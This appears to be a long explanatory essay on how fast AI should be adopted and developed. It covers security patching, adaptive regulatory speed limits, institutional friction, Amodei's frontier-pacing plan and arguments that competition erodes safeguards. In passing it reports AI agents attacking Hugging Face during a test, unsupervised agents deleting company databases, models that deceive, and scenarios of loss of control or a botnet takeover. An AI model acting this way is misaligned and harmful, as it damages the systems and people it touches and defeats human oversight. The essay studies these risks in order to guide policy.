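Correcting mistakes in use means changing systems while people depend on them. For most faults, an organisation can test the correction properly first. Security flaws are harder to handle, because attackers may exploit them during the testing.

AI has made this choice more urgent. It helps both researchers and attackers find flaws faster. Publishing a patch, software that repairs a flaw, can also reveal the flaw to anyone who studies the patch. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports Google's warning that criminals now use language models to identify flaws from the patches that fix them. Organisations that have not yet installed a patch are then in more danger than before its release. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in the story, thinks AI is still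 better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

Suppose an organisation can install a security patch now or test it for a week first. The unpatched flaw carries a 0.5% chance of a successful attack each day, and an attack would do 100 units of damage, so waiting a week adds about 3.4 units of expected damage. If testing cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 20% to 2%, and an outage does 20 units of damage, testing prevents 3.6 units and is just worth the wait. If AI raises the daily chance of a successful attack to 2%, waiting adds about 13 units, and the organisation should install the patch immediately despite a one-in-five chance of breaking its own systems. Installing it on a few machines first would reduce that risk but leave the others exposed for longer.

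A run of outages in November 2026 brought this problem to public attention, although the evidence ties only one of them to security patching:

| Organisation | What happened | Cause given | Attributed to security patching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network went offline | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |
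| Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer, which surfaced during a server upgrade | No; Microsoft did not give the fix's purpose |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A nationwide halt to departures lasted more than four hours | A network malfunction | No |
| United Airlines | Flights left late | A failure in its own systems | No |
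| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transfers were late | A software bug that affected internal hardware | No |
| Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and other services failed | An internal update | No |
| Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A "technical issue" | No |

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up after organisations patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers many websites. AI had helped find those flaws the month before. Clayton included the NSA's network among the systems affected, but the agency mentioned only maintenance. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

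Senator Mark Warner nevertheless saw good reason to believe that the disruptions were unintended consequences of making systems safer. The stated causes better support a more modest claim than his, that ordinary changes to large systems can break them, whatever the purpose of the change. Microsoft's fix had been in place for months before its defect caused trouble, so a few weeks without problems are weak evidence that a repair is sound.

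AI that finds flaws is worth adopting early because attackers will have it anyway. But finding a hundred flaws a week helps little if an organisation can safely repair only ten, and publishing the other ninety may make things worse. An early adopter therefore has to speed up testing and recovery as well as discovery.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, but the arguments for early and gradual adoption each consider only one of these. Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, model both. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to expand a technology that may be good or bad for society. It can stop expanding but cannot shrink what it has already built. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gives gains more weight relative to harms than society would, perhaps because other people bear much of the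 damage.

The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mixture of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can do well with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may grow in each period and changes as public evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only the public evidence. The firm may expand the technology at any rate up to the cap.

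Suppose a firm wants to sell a diagnostic AI system to 100 hospitals over two years, and no hospital can stop using it after starting. For each hospital using the system, society gains 1 unit a year if it is sound and loses 4 if it is faulty. There is a 15% chance that the system is faulty, and a year of accident records from at least ten hospitals would be enough to find out.

The regulator's best plan is to allow the system in ten hospitals in the first year. If the records are good, it allows all 100 in the second year, and if they are bad, it keeps the cap at ten. Over the two years, a sound system then brings society a benefit of 10 + 100 = 110, and a faulty one does harm of 40 + 40 = 80. The average result is 81.5 (0.85 × 110 − 0.15 × 80). If the firm went to 100 hospitals immediately, the average would be 50, because a faulty system would do much more damage. If the cap stayed at ten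 whatever the records showed, the average would be 5.

No policy can guarantee more than 81.5, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then even a regulator with complete control could do no better than its own best plan. The cap never yields less than 81.5 on average. If the firm secretly discovers a fault and would bear enough of the damage to care, it sells to nobody and society avoids the loss of 80. If it hardly cares about the damage, it expands to the cap and society gets the result the regulator planned for. The firm is more eager to expand than society is, so society would also want slower expansion whenever the firm chooses to stay below the cap.

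This guarantee can delay a good system. A firm that already knew its system was sound would still have to spend a year at ten hospitals, because the regulator couldn't distinguish it from a reckless firm. The cap gives the best result in the worst case, but a regulator that knew more about the firm could sometimes do better.

The regulator also doesn't need to bind itself in advance. After a year of good records, it will want to raise the cap, and after bad ones it will want to hold it, which is what the rule prescribes. A promise to keep the cap at ten for two years would be less believable, because the firm would know from the start that the regulator would want to break it once the records came back clean. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible sizes, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator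 will never prefer to replace later. This result applies to a regulator that wants what society wants, and gives no protection against one that gives in to lobbying.

The case for a cap depends heavily on the assumption that growth is irreversible. If the hospitals could drop a faulty system without difficulty, the first year at full scale would be far less dangerous, and Gans's argument for early adoption would be stronger. If some uses are easier to reverse than others, a single cap will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

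The guarantee also fails if firms are more cautious than society. A hospital that fears lawsuits more than it values better diagnoses may adopt a useful system too slowly, and a cap cannot speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has a single firm, so it also leaves out rivalry between developers. Their framework can, however, include another benefit of going slowly, which is that safety research or new laws could make a dangerous technology safe over time. If this is harder at a large scale, the regulator should account for it when setting the cap.

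Measurement may be the hardest requirement in practice. The regulator has to observe how far the technology has spread and stop any firm that exceeds the cap. A count of hospitals is easy to check, but it doesn't show when a hospital starts using the system for ten times as many patients. The regulator also needs evidence that would look different if the system were faulty. If hospitals don't check diagnoses, the error log could be empty even when the system is faulty, and a regulator who took that as good news could raise the cap.

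## The case that institutions already slow AI enough

A regulator's speed limit would add little if organisations already took up AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They expect models to keep improving, but they argue that benefits and harms arise mostly when people deploy those models, and that deployment is slow for reasons a better model doesn't remove.

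Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They also describe resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their view is roughly that friction gives institutions time to adapt, but that governments still have to use that time to reform them.

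### Why use lags behind invention

In the 2025 essay, diffusion means the spread of AI products through society, after a model is invented and products are built on it. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but diffusion may also require new habits, workflows and laws.

The pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, on any given day nearly a year after OpenAI released the first ones. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. Habit had slowed adoption only while users had to choose a model themselves. It may not slow adoption in an office whose software supplier adds AI in a routine update.

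Organisations have more to change than individuals do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to work this out by experiment. AI probably requires something similar, since much of what an organisation knows is not written down where a model could learn it.

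The comparison is better evidence about AI's benefits than about its dangers. David's 40 years are the time the gains took to appear, and electric dynamos were already widespread by then. An office can likewise add AI to a process without reforming it, gain almost nothing, and still pass the system's mistakes on to the people it serves.

### Caution in high-stakes work

AI should spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind current language models.

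Safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly, because testers struggle to foresee how a complicated model will behave in use. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already identified the condition. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely expand each round of road testing much beyond the last. Regulators also slow adoption, as the US Food and Drug Administration does by supervising medical devices.

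This evidence shows that institutions are slow to adopt *complicated* models, but not that they are slow to automate decisions. The 50 uses had become common, and the Arkansas home-care algorithm was also a simple system. Institutional friction kept newer methods out of many offices but was less effective at keeping out bad systems. Epic's tool reached hospitals before anyone caught its flaw, and New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

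### What the adoption figures measure

Far more people have tried AI than there are firms that use it or processes that can't run without it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In 2025 the newsletter had played down ChatGPT's early growth, noting that it reached 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million. OpenAI's total is now six times that, so the slowdown didn't last. But weekly users include people who only ask for a recipe once a week. The 2025 essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

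The best American source on firms' use of AI is the Census Bureau's regular business survey. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts a steady rise since then, through October 2026, for firms of every size.

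That rise makes a popular reading of the older data, that corporate adoption was stagnating, look premature. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* gave this reading of Census figures released in November 2025, partly because use at the largest firms had fallen sharply.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found much higher AI adoption than the Census did, probably in part because the Census includes many very small firms.

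| What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use OpenAI's products in a given week | 1.2 billion | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| US working-age adults who use generative AI at work every day | 12.6%, up from 12.1% a year earlier | August 2025 | Mint |
| US firms with 250 or more employees that used AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| US firms with 20 to 49 employees that did so | 23.8% | October 2026 | Willison |
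| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI | 69% | Early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Executives' own average use | 1.5 hours a week | Early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | About 12%, up from 11% a year earlier | 2024 | AI as Normal Technology |

These figures generally fit the view that adoption is broad but shallow. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on employment over six months. This is mildly reassuring about whether firms could go back to working without AI, because most of the people who could do the work without it are probably still there.

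The figure for doctors comes from an American Medical Association survey in which most respondents used AI in some form, including for routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The newsletter uses it to argue that wide use in a risky profession doesn't mean risky use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI, once it exists, will be slow to spread. The medical figures can't show which side is right, since they predate the current models by about two years.

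None of the figures in the table measures how many processes would stop without AI. Hours of use are a particularly bad substitute for that count, because a program that sets every benefit award overnight takes up none of the staff's time, even though thousands of people's incomes depend on it.

Surveys of managers can also miss staff who use AI without their employer's approval. According to Mint, one survey found 37% of Americans using generative AI at work in September 2025, when the Census figure for firms was about 10%. The surveys put different questions to different groups, so the gap doesn't measure hidden use. But an employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot skips the purchasing rules, tests and legal review that are meant to slow AI's adoption, and the employer can't correct errors from a tool it doesn't know about.

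### Much more code, slightly more software

Software is a hard test for this view, because few regulations restrict AI use there and adoption has been fast. The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* puts the AI-assisted share of new US code at 5% in 2022 and 29% in early 2025. If institutions still slow AI in software, they probably slow it more in medicine or government.

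In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that edit code alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

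Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A one-stage version of their model shows how strong that limit is:

final output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

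A is the amount of code and H is the human work of checking and releasing it, both set to 1 before AI. The elasticity is 0.25, which makes the exponent (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are an assumption. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays at 1, final output rises by only 24%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by 26%.

The fact that AI hasn't replaced software engineers is good evidence for this view, because the tools are excellent and developers wanted to use them. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain it by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a person will answer for. AI has sped up the building, but they expect the other two parts to stay hard to automate even as models improve, partly because societies can insist that a human remain accountable.

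But the limit lasts only as long as people keep doing that work. If H in the formula doubled as well, because AI made checking twice as productive, final output would rise to about 2.3 times its old level. A manager could also release more software by dropping the checks, but the results would be worse.

Reviewers also have to check much more code than the count of releases suggests. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, or roughly 13 times as many for each release. In separate records from volunteers, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, code that agents wrote without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written code. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly. Their data also leave out most software that organisations build for internal use, a serious gap here because that software includes many of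 the embedded systems in banks and benefits offices.

### Resilience instead of limits on development

If harm arises at deployment, deployment is also the natural place to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose most attempts to restrict who can develop powerful models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and that restrictions would leave fewer suppliers and so encourage a monoculture. They would rather put the effort into reporting failures, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems and giving defenders good tools.

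Proponents of this view use computer security as their model. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so software became safer. In the early years, though, teenagers managed to bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the friction that slows institutions does not slow attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around AI. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies to be at real risk. They think restricting models would gain at most a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best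 ones.

They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and even a few months' delay could be valuable to a hospital with many unpatched flaws. The bigger problem for their argument is that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they say the US government is bad at all three. Slow institutions therefore delay both reckless deployments and preparations for when those deployments fail.

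### When the harm falls on outsiders

The main objection to relying on friction is that it is weakest where an organisation's mistakes mostly hurt other people. Doctors have to worry about malpractice suits and professional codes, but the Arkansas agency lost little when its algorithm cut people's home care. Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt AI too early because some of the harm falls on others.

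Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known remedies. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines saved money by endangering workers or customers until inspections, liability and labelling rules made them bear more of the cost. Carelessness has also been expensive in at least one newer industry, self-driving cars. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

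They concede that social media went differently. A car crash has an obvious cause, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media's effects.

Many uses of embedded AI seem closer to social media than to cars in this respect. Someone wrongly denied a loan by a bank's software usually can't tell that it made a mistake, let alone that it made the same mistake with a thousand other people. Regulators can make the bank pay only after someone finds the pattern. So the historical cases support the claim that institutions can eventually correct such harms, but not the stronger claim that they already slow AI enough to keep the damage small.

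### How to tell whether friction is failing

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were fast enough. When they wrote in 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they called the adoption rate of new applications a key metric. The share of firms using AI would be a poor warning sign, however. Suppose ten reviewers at a benefits office each have 420 minutes a day to check an AI system's recommendations. They can spend ten minutes on each case if there are 420 a day but only one minute if there are 4,200, and a survey would count the office as an AI user in both situations.

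Better measures would be the minutes of human review per decision and how often reviewers overrule the system. A low overrule rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, so an inspector could insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. In software, the warning sign would be the number of releases growing nearly as fast as the amount of code while defects per release also rose.

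Regulators could also record how soon after launch a new kind of model starts making consequential decisions. If hospitals let new models set drug doses within months, the prediction that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work would be wrong. An organisation could switch its AI off for a day, under safe conditions, to see which work stops.

Careless use may be the hardest thing to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases attract attention because such carelessness is unusual. They may be right, but nobody has a good count. They call the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in the data.

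## The case for slowing the most capable models themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent harm at the point where organisations deploy AI. Supporters of slowing the models themselves reply that limits on use would often come too late. A developer can lose control of a model before any customer has it, and criminals ignore limits on use. Lawmakers also write limits for today's models, which may be out of date before the law takes effect.

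In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei warned that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. At that stage, he wanted governments to treat frontier models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

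By September, Amodei no longer thought testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Developers were increasingly using AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to build the next, new models arrive faster, but people still need just as long to examine each one. Amodei wrote that this was the main reason progress had sped up drastically since about the summer.

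Later evidence supports him on the speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the change came from AI's own help, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. This is still far from a runaway process. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November Amodei thought models could not yet build their successors without people, but might soon.

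The other development was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The dates and the sum are his guesses. The incident supports his general point better than his forecast, because a rule about how customers may use a model would not have applied to agents still in testing.

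### Why slow down now and not in 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Its signers wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. Amodei did not sign, because he worried that slowing development could do more harm than good, according to *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill.

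Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can examine how it happens and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

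In the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder proposes that developers use a slowdown to run their operations more carefully, work on giving models human values, test models for longer, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

This is a good explanation of why extra time is more useful to alignment researchers now than it was in 2023, but the argument is weaker for everyone else. Governments didn't need a dangerous model to set up incident reporting or find out which public offices relied on AI, and they could have started both during a six-month pause.

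The two proposals also differ in what would end the delay. The letter set a minimum length of time, whereas Amodei wants developers to take as long as they need to make a model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that it is safe. A fixed pause is easier to check but may end before anyone has solved any safety problems. Amodei's version avoids that problem only if people can agree on what counts as safe enough.

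### Evaluators, democracies and China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer would take in a team of outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and The Indian Express reports that its evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Without this kind of check, a company that promised to go slowly could speed up in secret.

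The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would probably need government help, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The third is an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

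*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would include such a speed limit. One version would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If six more generations lay between today's systems and a dangerous level, and each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the total delay would be 360 to 540 days, roughly the low end of the year or two Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

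### Slowing research or withholding release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. But he disagreed about the legal obstacle, saying in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin.

Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI and had signed the 2023 letter, wrote that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

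For a hospital or a benefits office, the two approaches look much the same at first, since no new model arrives in either case. But a developer that only withholds release can still use its best model to build a better one, so recursive self-improvement continues. Withholding release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Musk's version therefore addresses neither of Amodei's concerns, although it would keep new tools away from criminals for a while.

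Delaying releases without slowing development could also make the eventual change more abrupt. If a company develops three generations of models in a year and releases only the last, its customers must adapt to three generations of change at once.

### What a slower frontier would do for systems already in use

Slower releases would give organisations that depend on AI fewer replacements to test. Suppose a hospital needs four months to test a new model, and its supplier releases one every three months. The hospital must skip versions or install some that it hasn't finished testing. If the supplier releases one every six months, the hospital can test each one with two months to spare.

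Each replacement can also introduce a new fault. If one in ten does, a hospital that makes eight replacements in two years has a 57% chance of getting at least one new fault, compared with 34% if it makes four.

Slower development of frontier models would also give defenders more time to patch their systems before attackers get better tools. Amodei says Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

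But pacing would not fix or limit models already installed. An office could still give an existing model more cases or remove the person who checks its decisions. Pacing might also prolong some faults, since an office whose model makes frequent mistakes would wait longer for a better one.

In June, Amodei proposed a power to reverse a model's release, which would reach systems already in use. But it would apply only to the four dangers on his list, which don't include miscalculated benefits. Using it would also interrupt the work of everyone who relied on the model.

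Amodei doesn't want adoption to slow along with capability. He worries more that regulators will delay useful applications of AI, such as new drugs, than that they will miss the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman's cautious planner would limit the spread of even a model that had stopped improving, so people who want gradual adoption would need rules beyond Amodei's.

### Whether rivals would catch up

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei partly shares this objection. He thinks American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to keep advancing.

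Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by delaying, but according to WPXI, he estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American developers could delay by only nine months in total before losing it.

In reply, he proposes lengthening the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing unauthorised distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a better model's outputs. He argues that a longer lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. But these restrictions may make negotiation harder. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to shut the country out of AI governance.

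Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, particularly when judged by whether China would push the frontier far forward by itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he doubts that the Chinese threat is a strong objection even to a full pause. His view is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. If they can advance just as fast without American models, the nine-month limit holds.

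### Delayed benefits and sudden jumps

Amodei also worries about the harm that slowing AI could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much it improves safety. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the equivalent of 50 years of AI's benefits. A one-year delay gives up one year of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction well, so people who agree about the value of new medicines can still disagree about how much to slow AI down.

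Delaying more capable models would sacrifice less than it first appears. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take years to absorb new models, then for part of the delay few of them could have used the better models anyway. Amodei, who wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process. If accepting simulations shortened approval by a year, it would make up for a one-year delay in the models that discover drugs.

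Slowing the most capable models might even bring the benefits sooner. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A bad accident could provoke a ban that lasted longer than any planned slowdown. Kalra similarly worried about a public backlash against self-driving cars.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause could make a sudden jump in capability more likely. While training stops, chips improve and researchers find better methods, so the first model after the pause may be far ahead of the last one before it. This objection is strong against a single long halt but weaker against a short wait after every model, because each new model can then be about as large an advance as before, with more time between them. A sudden jump becomes more likely again if developers merely withhold release, as Musk expects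 them to.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car, not slow it from 90 km/h to 50. After Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. Over six generations, these waits add up to 12 weeks at most. Representative Greg Casar wants a law banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

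Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and that he believes developers can build it safely. To separate these reasons, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the dispute is mainly about enforcement, and otherwise it is about whether careful development is safe enough. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that it is.

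Others distrust the plan because of who proposed it. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) nevertheless agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. David Sacks, an investor, also questioned Amodei's motives.

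Support from competitors only partly answers the objection. Altman and Musk had less reason than Amodei to protect Anthropic's lead, but every large developer might gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Musk also sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. A petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development had broader support, with signatures from more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

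The motives matter less if someone independent can enforce the limits. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In November, Amodei partly addressed this objection by asking for legislation, and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". Without such a law, an evaluator who finds that a company is going too fast can report it but cannot make the company stop.

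## The case that competition wears limits away, and the record so far

Amodei's plan works only if companies and governments keep to limits that require them to give something up, and a fifth group of writers expects that they won't. These writers argue that whoever is first to drop any limit gains an advantage, and that rivals then have to follow.

The best-known versions of this argument end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Attempts to contain ordinary damage could fail long before that, for instance if one hospital stopped having pharmacists check an AI system's drug doses because the hospital across town had already stopped.

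### How limits would erode

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, and widens the gap between those goals and the ones people care about. A police force can reduce complaints by treating people better or by discouraging them from complaining, and the second may be easier for software that optimizes for fewer complaints. At first people notice such failures and correct them with better measures and extra rules. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to work out the corrections, and that AI also optimizes for something measurable. Christiano thought some countries might seriously slow AI down, but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

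Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a story driven by competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that manages their staff and recommends profitable decisions. Those that automate most make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another in what Critch calls a "production web". He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, with the same ending each time. The pressure to produce keeps the process going whichever company takes each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one member wanders off. Restraining a single company therefore achieves little. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies. Their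 economies boom, and the stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to government and culture. Institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people can lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people forgo under a limit, the more they gain by getting round it.

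People might also fail to respond to a slow loss of checks. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve one decisive event, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. In its scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Markets crash, and people trust one another too little to organise a recovery. Smaller problems can accumulate in the same way. If a government can repair ten faults a month and twelve arise, no single month looks alarming, but after five years it has 120 unrepaired faults.

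The argument has four premises, all of which critics have challenged: whoever removes a check gains by it, the harm falls mostly on others, people come to depend on the unchecked system, and those who might object lose the power to do so.

### When dropping a check pays

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems more control. Suppose two lenders each handle 100,000 applications a year and pay $15 to have a person review each one. If one stops the reviews, it saves $1.5 million a year and can offer cheaper loans, so the other must match its prices or lose customers.

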